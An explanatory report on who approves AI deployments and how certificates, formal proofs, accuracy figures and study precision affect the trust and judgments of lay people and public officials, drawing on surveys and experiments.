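# How evidence of tested AI behaviour persuades non-specialists to approve deployment

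## Who approves AI systems, and what evidence are they shown?

Before a company, hospital or public service starts using an AI system, an approver, meaning a person or body with the authority to allow it, has to agree. Most approvers are not specialists in AI, and they seldom test a system themselves. They rely on test results, certificates, auditors' opinions and statements of the remaining risk, all prepared by others. They are sometimes persuaded by evidence that shouldn't change their minds.

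### The approvers and their powers

A company's board of directors has the final say, but it rarely rules on individual pieces of software. It sets how much risk the company will accept, leaves most approvals within that limit to executives, and can delay, refuse or put conditions on projects large enough to come before the board. AI quickly became a common board topic. In June 2026, 65% of 132 directors of publicly traded companies placed it among the top five issues on their agendas, compared with 27% in early 2025, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026).

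PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which drew on about 600 directors of US public companies, found AI to be the leading gap in boards' capabilities. In BCG's *Sixty-One Percent of CEOs Say Their Boards Are Rushing AI Transformation* (2026), board members with less confidence in their knowledge of AI more often thought that their company was adopting it too slowly. This correlation comes from a consultancy's survey and concerns the pace of adoption in general, so it can't show how anyone would vote on a particular system.

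Governments often have written rules on who may approve an AI system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about people. A questionnaire sorts each system into one of four impact levels. It has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Under the 2023 text, the two lower levels needed no special approval. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both upper levels, a human had to make the final decision in each case. The 2023 text also made the official who ran the programme responsible for completing the questionnaire, so the programme's own answers determined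 what approval the system needed. In November 2024, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels too. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the changes.

Ministers can approve a system with limits and conditions, and can later withdraw approval. The UK government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains how the Secretary of State authorises self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The vehicle must drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road ready to step in. The safety principles that guide the minister must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation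 can cover one vehicle or a whole type, but only in the places and circumstances in which the vehicle meets the requirements, for example motorways in daylight. The minister can attach conditions, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, without the company's consent if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The scheme is still taking effect in stages. Gardner (2026) described a call for evidence on the approval rules that was open in January, and Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations* (2026) records further provisions taking effect on 15 May.

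Hospital managers decide only for their own wards, whereas a regulator's ruling binds a whole market. They can decline to buy a tool, try it in one department, or require a clinician to confirm every output. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara gives a patient triage tool as an example of a system that needs a documented and regularly repeated risk assessment because of its consequences for people.

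### What the evidence consists of

A few terms recur in the papers that approvers receive, and the example of a lift in a block of flats is enough to show how they differ.

Testing means trying a system on chosen cases and recording what happens. To test a lift, for example, engineers load it, run it a few thousand times and press the buttons in awkward orders. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weakness of testing is that a test set is finite, while users might supply any input.

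Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range. For the lift, the property might be that the motor never runs while the doors are open, whatever anyone presses. Tausch and colleagues' own example is a robo-adviser, software that invests a customer's money. Write x for the customer's answers and f(x) for the portfolio that the software picks. Part of the property is then

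∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

or in words: for every possible customer, if the customer is averse to risk, the portfolio is low-risk. A program called a solver either establishes that no exception exists or returns one. Tausch and colleagues call the resulting reliability absolute, which is true only of the property as somebody wrote it down. Whether "low risk" in the formula matches what a nervous saver means by it is a question outside the proof.

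Certification is a statement by a recognised body that a product or process meets a published standard, such as the inspection plate inside a lift. Its value as evidence depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Legara points boards to, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate against it does not give an error rate for any particular tool.

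An audit examines a system or organisation against set criteria, and can be done by its own staff, a contractor or an independent body. For example, an auditor might check a lift maintenance firm's logbooks to confirm that the monthly inspections took place. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A lift's safety case might be accepted for a block of flats but not for a hospital, where the lift has to carry beds during a power cut.

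Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. For example, a lift with good brakes, door sensors and an alarm will still occasionally strand someone.

All of these rely on verification, which means checking, by testing or by proof, that a system's behaviour meets a stated requirement. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guide to checking analysis, including AI models, distinguishes this from validation, which means checking that the system suits its purpose. For example, a lift could pass verification because it meets its specification but fail validation because it is too narrow for the wheelchairs it needs to carry.

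### From test log to decision paper

The AQuA Book also sets out who handles the evidence. An analyst does the work and tests it. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews the analyst's checks and adds others. A senior official then scrutinises and signs off the work of both, and the commissioner, who asked for the work, accepts it and uses it. The AQuA Book calls the official who signs off the "approver", a narrower job than allowing a system into use. The documents get shorter along the way, from logs and technical documentation to an assurance statement that briefly describes the checks and the known limitations.

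A numerical example makes it easiest to see what goes missing. A hypothetical supplier tests version 3.1 of a triage tool on the records of 2,150 past patients. It excludes 150 incomplete records. On the other 2,000, the tool agrees with a senior nurse 1,900 times. Of the 100 disagreements, 40 are among the 200 patients aged over 80.

The test log holds all of this, case by case, and each later document leaves some of it out without stating anything false. The technical report gives 95% agreement overall, a table by age with 80% for the oldest group, and a footnote on the missing 150 cases. If the tool had got all of those wrong, the overall figure would be 88%. The report omits individual cases, so a reader can't tell whether a typical error left a patient with a heart attack waiting or moved one with a sprained ankle to the front. The summary keeps the 95% but omits the table and the footnote.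 In the decision paper, the hospital's managers read that the supplier has tested the tool and that it meets the requirement. They see neither the 95% nor the version tested, which matters because the supplier has since moved on to version 3.3.

The example is invented, but published complaints match it fairly well. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of AI evaluations, describes results that are scattered across documents and full of technical terms, with too little context for readers to tell whether they apply to their intended use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, adds that technical reports present scores without showing what is missing. In its interviews with practitioners, nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether someone else could reproduce a score, while every policy participant wanted to know whether the developer or an outsider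 had reported it.

Sending approvers the whole test log wouldn't help them decide. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. Lay participants complained about the report's length and jargon, while a developer and a compliance expert valued its detail. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that highly technical output without context can make a decision harder, and that leaders most need the gist of a system's value and risk. Somebody therefore has to condense the evidence, and the main question is which facts to keep. A sensible minimum is the verification record, which states who checked what, on which version, how, and with what result. A useful addition is the test coverage, meaning the share and kinds of real operating conditions that the tests represent.

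The best-known case of evidence losing detail before it reaches decision-makers comes from spaceflight. During the launch of the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing. Boeing engineers studied the possible damage while the crew was in orbit, and NASA's managers heard the conclusion that the foam had probably done no harm. The same presentation included a warning sign, which was that the foam was 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested, according to an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information, reported in The New York Times (2003). Tufte thought the managers had seen a filtered version of an executive summary, "like a double filtering". The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

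The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam for the accident. The cultural problems included barriers that kept critical safety information from getting through and stifled professional disagreement. *PowerPoint Makes You Dumb* (Thompson, 2003) reports that the investigators also criticised NASA for relying on slides in place of technical reports, but given those barriers, a clearer slide might not have been enough to prevent the accident.

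### Two routes to persuasion

In the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, a message can persuade by two routes. On the central route, people think the content through, which the model calls "elaboration". They follow the argument, look for gaps and compare it with what they know. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that take little effort to read, such as who signed the document or whose logo is on it. Elaboration is more likely when people have the motivation and ability to do it, so readers are more likely to rely on these cues when a paper is too long or too technical for them to work through.

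Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, apply these theories to AI. For instance, a sign that a regulatory body has certified a system can trigger what they call the authority heuristic, the habit of adopting an authority's opinion. People rely on such shortcuts because they often work and nobody can scrutinise everything. Problems arise when a shortcut has little basis, such as assuming a system is capable because it offers explanations. The same certificate may reassure one director immediately and lead another to ask which standard was applied, which version, and what the inspectors examined.

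Directors seem likely to take the peripheral route. Jørgensen (2026) observes in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that they serve part-time, meet only periodically and rely heavily on what management presents. However, Liao and Sundar's conceptual model describes people who use AI products, and approvers are in a different position. They answer for the outcome, which ought to raise their motivation, and they can call in an expert when they lack the ability to judge for themselves. How far this moves them back to the central route would have to be tested.

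### When a signal is worth something

Whether a cue deserves attention depends partly on how easily a bad system could display it. Signalling theory deals with situations in which one party knows more than the other, as a developer knows more than a hospital. Its central idea is that a signal carries information when it is costly to fake. Suppose that approval is worth G to a developer, and that producing some signal costs c₁ if the system is safe and c₂ if it is not. The signal separates the two kinds of developer when

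c₁ < G < c₂

so that it pays to send it with a safe system and doesn't pay with an unsafe one. A line in a brochure costs both developers nothing and fails the condition. Months of hostile testing by outsiders who will publish whatever they find come much closer, because a developer with a bad system stands to lose far more than the fee.

Liao and Sundar urge the industry to prefer "expensive" cues of this kind, such as thorough documentation, audit trails and certification by established review boards. They count any investment of time, development or infrastructure as an expense, which is a looser test than the condition above. If careful and careless developers pay the same fee, it mostly screens out those short of money, and Liao and Sundar warn that expensive cues could push smaller firms aside.

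Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood their system. AI tools can now produce coherent-looking documents without anyone having that understanding. In the terms above, c₂ has dropped towards c₁, so a polished document no longer distinguishes people who understand their system from people who don't.

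### What persuades, and what ought to

Researchers can learn what persuades approvers by varying the evidence they are shown and recording their decisions. Whether a piece of evidence should persuade them is a separate question, which depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. For example, a seal that every applicant receives is equally likely in both cases, so it should not influence approvers, even if it persuades many of them.

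Trust is calibrated when it is as strong as the evidence warrants. Tausch and colleagues call it misuse when people trust too much and rely on a system that will fail them, and disuse when they trust too little and refuse one that would have helped. Liao and Sundar describe measuring calibration by changing the quality of the underlying system and checking whether trust changes with it. An experiment in which a label raises trust therefore does not yet show that the label does any good, because trust may have risen just as much for poor systems as for sound ones, which would make people worse at telling them apart.

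No known experiment has tested how people with real authority to approve an AI system respond to verified evidence about it. Existing studies observed consumers, buyers, safety engineers, and officials judging other kinds of programme, and the findings from each group apply only partly to people who approve AI systems.

Calibrated trust also does not require an approver to become an engineer. Barrett and colleagues distinguish direct grasp, where decision-makers can reconstruct and defend a piece of the argument themselves, from warranted deference, where they cannot, but know what the piece is for and can give reasons for trusting the people who produced it. They propose that each decision-maker keep a list of what he or she does not understand and mark whether the decision depends on each item. Under their method, a gap can stay if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise the decision-maker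 has to close the gap or justify deferring to others on it, and being unable to do either is a reason not to decide. They have worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried its tests of understanding on actual decision-makers.

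## Do certificates, proofs and accuracy figures make lay people trust an AI system more?

They sometimes do, but the effect depends heavily on what the researchers showed people. In some experiments, people trusted an AI system more after learning it had a certification label, but in others, a label or a mathematical proof made no general difference. Participants judged the systems from the position of possible users, customers or job applicants.

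### Experiments in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Respondents rated the same systems again, supposing that each had earned the label.

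Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose too, by 8.4 and 4.6 points. The largest effect size was 0.51, which researchers conventionally call medium:

average change ÷ spread of the changes = 9.12 ÷ 17.92 = 0.51

This calculation divides the change by how much changes varied between respondents, whereas studies that compare separate groups divide by how much the ratings themselves vary. The second method gives 9.12 ÷ 30.76, or about 0.30, which is the fairer figure to compare with the other experiments.

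Nobody in the survey rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the rise could come from asking people again. Between the two ratings, respondents also answered whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71% said yes, and they may then have felt awkward giving the same score as before. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

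*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared separate groups, which avoids the problem of repeated ratings. In the first, 128 people imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system to decide whom to interview. Those who saw a label for "trustworthy AI" scored 0.95 points higher on trust in the system's competence, on a seven-point scale, and 1.10 points higher on intention to use it. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The short label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points and the long one by 2.63.

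The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. It used the long label again, and the difference was 0.79 points (5.06 against 4.27), less than a third of the earlier figure. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because participants in the first two experiments were recruited through social media and direct messages, had an average age of about 28 and lived mostly in Germany.

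Even the 0.79-point difference probably overstates the label's effect. Everyone in the third experiment read that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and the comparison group then read that this system had not. Reading that probably made them think worse of the system than if nobody had mentioned labels, so the 0.79 points include any such drop as well as whatever the label added.

In the same experiment, two groups rated the same unlabelled system after rating another system. Participants who had seen a label on the first system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label on either. Their intention to use it was 3.03, compared with 3.32.

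### Experiments in which they did not

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals to verify the system, although verification seals were the kind they understood least.

Tausch and colleagues compared a proof and a certificate in an experiment on robo-advisers. They asked 520 people, recruited in Germany through an online panel, to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. The first group read nothing about how the software had been checked. The second read that TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety checks, had certified it. The third read that a formal proof had shown that it worked correctly. The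 fourth group had a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust was slightly lower in the two groups with an assurance, but the differences between the three software groups were not significant (p = 0.52). The sums invested did not differ significantly either, in averages (p = 0.54) or in ranks (p = 0.42).

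The paper's full title asks whether formal verification is "decisive for investment behavior". Its results don't show that it is. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified adviser, which could easily give the impression of a decisive effect. But participants could type any sum and mostly chose round ones, with clusters at figures such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people moving from one cluster to another can shift the median a long way. The average was about €4,300 higher, and a rough calculation from the spread of all the answers puts the 95% confidence interval for that difference between about −€3,300 and +€11,900. A proof might therefore raise investment modestly, have no effect, or even lower it a little. The verified group also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

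One measure that did rise was how well participants said they understood what the adviser did and where its limits lay. The average rating was 2.95 with no information, 3.16 with a certificate and 3.30 with a proof. Participants had read only a few sentences about the proof, and the study did not test whether they understood it. An approver could likewise leave a meeting feeling better informed about a system without being able to say what had been proved.

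### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that some researchers told participants what the assurance did not cover. In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, the certified group read that the certificate did not ensure that the software worked correctly, and the verified group read that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a panel of experts had confirmed that the system met the criteria for trustworthy AI, with no such warning. None of these experiments tested the same label with and without a statement of its limits, so this explanation is still a guess, though a fairly strong one.

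The label's wording may also matter because it consists largely of the words "trustworthy AI", and people who then answer a questionnaire about trust may repeat what they have just read. de Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how participants had taken in the label, and that its novelty may limit how well the findings apply outside the experiment.

Tausch and colleagues mention a different explanation, which Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020 for seals on websites. They suggested that a seal raises trust only up to a tipping point, after which it adds nothing because people already trust the site enough. This explanation doesn't fit these studies well. Without a label, trust averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale in the robo-adviser experiment and 4.27 on a seven-point scale in the UK one. Both are about 54% of the way up their scales, yet only the UK participants responded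 to the label. The low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey started higher, at 67 out of 100, and their ratings still rose with a label.

The issuer matters, but it can't explain all of the disagreement. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. *Verified, not generated* (2026) found that students given AI-written course materials checked by an expert placed their trust in a checker they knew from tutorials, and it cautions that a stranger's name might carry less weight. But the UK participants responded to a label from an unnamed foundation, while German participants were unmoved by TÜV. The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues may also simply mean that people who trust institutions tend to trust new technology as well.

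Studies of online shopping disagreed in the same way before anyone put labels on AI. Of those that Tausch and colleagues review, one from 2008 found that seals had no effect on trust, and one from 2016 found that they increased it. Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications*, note that earlier researchers attributed such inconsistencies partly to users' poor understanding of certifications, which they blamed on how websites present them.

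The two experiments with null results also share a researcher, Magdalena Wischnewski, so they are less independent than experiments by two unconnected teams would be. On balance, a confident label with no stated limits probably raises lay people's trust by a small to moderate amount, but it is much less clear that an accurately described label does.

### Labels that can carry bad news

A label that is either present or absent does not clearly show when a system is poor. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a product without one may have failed the audit or never applied. A graded label, like the coloured scale on European food packets, avoids this problem.

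Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. Higher grades raised trust and reduced anxiety. Products without a label scored about the same as those with the intermediate grade, so people assumed a product's security was average when they had no information about it. They therefore trusted a product with a low grade less than one with no label.

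Participants trusted products more when the grade appeared as text, but would pay a larger premium for a better grade when the same information appeared as a graphic. Pfeuffer's follow-up with 100 people, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (2026), added product pictures and brand logos and used one grade for overall trustworthiness. Higher grades again increased trust. They also increased willingness to use the product and the price people thought it was worth, but opinions of the brand stayed the same.

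These two experiments come closer than the others to testing calibrated trust, because trust moved down as well as up. But the products were imaginary, so participants had little besides the grade to go on and could not have found out if it was wrong. Their trust followed the grade, so it would have followed the product's quality only as closely as the grades reflected that quality.

### Stated assurance against observed performance

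Assurances that people read beforehand matter less once they see, or think they see, how a system performs. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had earned them 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost them 3% a year. Trust in the adviser differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap for research of this kind. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 on average after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

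Participants gave the portfolio's return far more weight than it deserved. The researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible for it, and a good return doesn't show whether the portfolio suited the customer's appetite for risk, which is what the proof was meant to guarantee.

The same experiment tested whether a certificate or proof raises expectations, so that a failure reduces trust more in an assured adviser than in one without any assurance. The results were inconclusive. The fall in trust varied slightly between the four advisers (p = 0.038), but a follow-up comparison found no reliable difference between any two of them, and mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern. If anything, trust fell most for the human adviser, who had started with the most.

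A larger experiment did find signs of a backlash. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the research, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on it. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment reduced their trust. The backlash may have been clearer here because these participants used the system themselves, whereas the investors only read about a loss and could blame the market for it.

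People using the unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often when it was certified, perhaps because they were slower to dismiss it. This is a benefit, but only half of what a certificate should achieve, because good calibration also requires people to reject wrong advice.

Accuracy figures also compete with people's own experience of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that trust follows people's own estimates of a system's accuracy, so those who underestimate it become mistrustful. A published figure can correct a bad estimate, but people also form estimates from the few cases they happen to see, which are a poor guide. A system that is right 95% of the time will get ten cases in a row right about 60% of the time. One that is right 90% of the time makes twice as many mistakes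 but will still get ten in a row right about 35% of the time, so someone who has just seen ten correct answers can't easily tell which system they are watching.

Participants in the Swiss, British and German label experiments were not shown an error rate, so the experiments did not test whether a certificate and an accuracy figure together work better than either alone. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their survey, and some of them asked for an accuracy figure. One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%, and some worried that a label without this information could lead to "blind trust".

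### The expectation gap

Auditing researchers use the term "expectation gap" for cases where people assume a seal certifies more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe an early example from 1999, when Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but customers who saw it expected better products.

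The Swiss interviews show how this can happen with AI. Scharowski and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees whether each part of the label meant what they had assumed. Eleven said the security part did, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". The criteria under that heading include equal treatment of users and no price discrimination based on their data. A hospital manager who saw the same words on a diagnostic tool might assume someone had checked its error rates for men and women, or for different ethnic groups.

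Lay people can misread proofs in the same way. A pilot study in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) asked ten people about a password manager with an icon for formal verification. Six thought the icon referred to the password generator and the storage, three thought it covered the whole program, and one couldn't say. Some took it to mean that their passwords were safe. Participants still said they trusted the verified program more. The researchers suspected that their explanation of formal verification had added to the confusion, and in their main study they described only what it guaranteed. The sample was tiny and the program was ordinary software, but describing the guarantee is a sensible remedy, because a lay person can use a sentence like "The program will never store your password unencrypted" but not the term "formally verified".

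A more detailed label can reassure people without telling them how well the system performs. When de Almeida and colleagues added the names of the seven requirements to their label, trust in the system's competence rose by a further 0.55 points. Participants had learned what the label was supposed to cover, but not how well the system had done on any of the requirements.

*Verified, not generated* warns that a label can go on reassuring students after the checking behind it has become cursory, for example because there is too much material to check in the time available or because an update has changed the model's output. It recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when.

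### From consumers to approvers

Approvers differ from these participants in ways that could push the results in either direction. The robo-adviser's customers invested imaginary money, and Tausch and colleagues think the lack of real stakes may have made the adviser's quality seem unimportant. Approvers are accountable for the outcome, which should encourage them to read the evidence more closely. But they often decide on behalf of patients or citizens, who will bear most of any harm. A certificate also gives approvers a defence if the system fails, which a consumer hardly needs. No consumer experiment measures how much that defence appeals to approvers.

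Approving a system is also a different decision from using one. Consumers can try a product and stop using it, or follow its advice on some days and ignore it on others. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* distinguishes tasks in which users decide case by case how far to rely on a system from tasks in which they must trust it as a whole or not at all, as with a self-driving car. Approval is mostly of the second kind. The label experiments did cover whole systems, which is a point in their favour, but they measured how willing people would be to use a system themselves, so the sizes of their effects shouldn't be applied to approval decisions. For example, a rise of nine points in a Swiss survey doesn't mean that a certificate would persuade nine more board members in a hundred.

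The misunderstandings are more likely to carry over to board members, because they come from not knowing what a certificate or proof covers, which people don't learn by sitting on a board. A finance director who has never heard of formal verification starts with about as much knowledge as the robo-adviser's customers did. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professionals, such as people who buy robo-advisers for banks, may respond more strongly to proofs because they understand them better. This is plausible for a specialist in software purchasing, but less so for the executive who approves the purchase.

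Observed results probably also influence people who approve AI systems. Approvers often see a demonstration or hear how a trial went, and a smooth demonstration could outweigh a careful proof for them, just as a good return did for the imaginary investors. Before letting a demonstration outweigh a proof, an approver can ask how many cases it included and who chose them.

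## How do officials respond to results and to uncertainty?

Public officials resemble people who approve AI deployment more than consumers do, because they make or prepare decisions that mostly affect other people. Several experiments have tested how much a result changes officials' minds and whether its reliability makes any difference. None of these experiments involved AI; the officials judged policy programmes, many of them imaginary, such as cash payments to poor families or legal help for tenants facing eviction.

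### How far a result ought to move someone

A result should change someone's mind a lot if it is precise and the person was unsure beforehand. It should change it only a little if it is imprecise and the person had good grounds for the earlier view. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the earlier belief and the error in the result both follow a bell curve, then

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

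k = v₀ ÷ (v₀ + v₁)

Here v₀ is the variance of the person's earlier belief, which is larger when they were less sure, and v₁ is the variance of the result. A person with a weight k of 0 ignores the result, and a person with a weight of 1 adopts it completely.

Suppose an official expects a tutoring programme to raise a school's pass rate by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4. A study then reports a rise of 6 points. Studies usually show their precision as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. An interval of 4 to 8 points corresponds to a variance of about 1, and one of −2 to 14 points to a variance of about 16.

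| | Precise study (4 to 8) | Imprecise study (−2 to 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight on the result | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct new estimate | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Correct 95% range for the new belief | 3.4 to 7.0 | −0.7 to 6.3 |
| Estimate if the official gives both studies a weight of 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% range for that belief | 1.2 to 6.8 | 1.2 to 6.8 |

An official who neglects precision learns too little from the good study. The same official learns too much from the poor study and ends up almost certain that the programme helps, although it might do nothing.

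### Good news and imprecise news

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared people with this rule. The study surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid-agency staff and researchers, in roughly equal numbers.

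Respondents considered imaginary programmes, such as cash payments for sending children to school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They used sliders to spread probability over a row of possible effects, for instance 20% on a gain of one percentage point, 50% on two and 30% on three. This recorded both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw two made-up results, including one two points above or below their own estimate, with a narrow interval, a wide one or none. They set the sliders again, and the researchers calculated the weight k from the change.

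Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did, and were more confident in those expectations, despite knowing less about the programmes. All three groups then showed similar biases, giving results about 0.17 more weight when the news was good than when it was bad. The size of this bias is uncertain, because it fell to 0.08 and lost statistical significance when Vivalt and Coville kept only the people whose weights lay between 0 and 1. Only 55% of the weights were in that range, so many respondents were either careless with the sliders or reasoning in some other way.

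Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it. They estimated the extra weight officials gave to good news at 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Vivalt and Coville's estimate was 0.17, with a margin of about 0.12. The two results are consistent with either a small bias in both groups of officials or a real difference between the groups.

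The evidence that people neglect precision is more consistent across experiments, although Vivalt and Coville's direct test of this reached statistical significance in only one of three analyses. In their simulation, a typical respondent who read six studies of one programme would end up with a 95% range 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points that correct updating gives. The simulation pools policymakers with aid staff and researchers, and the result depends on the studies used.

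Respondents took some account of uncertainty. In another part of the survey, 308 of them saw real results and then divided money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide intervals cut the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that people who read the intervals correctly would have cut the share for cash payments by 14.5 points. By that estimate, respondents disliked uncertainty but underestimated how uncertain the results were.

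### Sample sizes against confidence intervals

To find out why, Vivalt and Coville ran a further experiment on 877 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used members of the public because officials at a workshop would not have been willing to take what looked like a maths test. Participants could win a bonus by guessing a programme's effect, and could bid up to 100 tokens to see a study before they gave their final answer. The researchers described the precision of the same study in three ways.

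| Tokens offered for a study | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct price, given participants' own beliefs | 39.80 | 4.91 |
| Average bid, shown the 95% interval | 22.43 | 17.39 |
| Average bid, shown the 99% interval | 24.02 | 18.49 |
| Average bid, shown the sample size | 25.87 | 14.61 |

The best study was worth about eight times as much as the worst. People who saw 95% intervals offered only 1.3 times as much for the best study as for the worst, and people who saw sample sizes offered 1.8 times as much. Showing sample sizes therefore removed only a small part of the error.

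Participants also bid more for a study reported with a 99% interval than for the same data reported with a 95% interval. The 99% interval is wider only because it has to capture the true value more often. Some people apparently took the higher percentage as a sign of a better study.

Officials also respond too weakly to sample size. Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities what effect an early childhood programme would have on children's cognitive skills in their area. Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could then offer some of them to learn the result of a real trial. They offered 45 tickets on average, and about 9% more for large trials than for small ones.

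After seeing a result, the officials gave it about a third of the weight and their earlier belief two-thirds. They changed their beliefs more after larger trials, but by less than the difference in size justified. The Colombian trial had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican trial had 130, so on simple assumptions the officials should have given the Colombian result 10.9 times as much weight, relative to their earlier belief, as the Jamaican one. They gave it 1.8 times as much. For the two American trials, the ratio should have been 37.9 and was 5.4.

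### What officials look for in a study

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked 2,079 officials in American state and local education agencies to choose between pairs of studies on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. She told them how each study was done but not what it found. Officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study of 2,000 pupils than one of 500, and 14 points more likely to choose a study done at ten sites than one done at a single site. They also preferred studies from places like their own. They were 0.3 points less likely to choose a study for each percentage point of difference between its share of poor pupils and their district's.

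Officials showed no clear preference for experiments over studies that merely compared charter school pupils with others, although federal guidance ranks experiments highest. Such comparisons can mislead because families who choose charter schools may differ from those who don't. An experiment that assigns places by lottery removes that difference. Officials who did better on a test of scientific reasoning were more likely to choose the lottery study.

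Sample size mattered much less in an experiment that showed respondents the findings. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, gave 1,713 American local government employees tables comparing two imaginary programmes on 15 features. Respondents were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance, even though focus groups are poorly suited to measuring outcomes such as eviction rates. Political support added 8.9 points, more than either sample size or study design.

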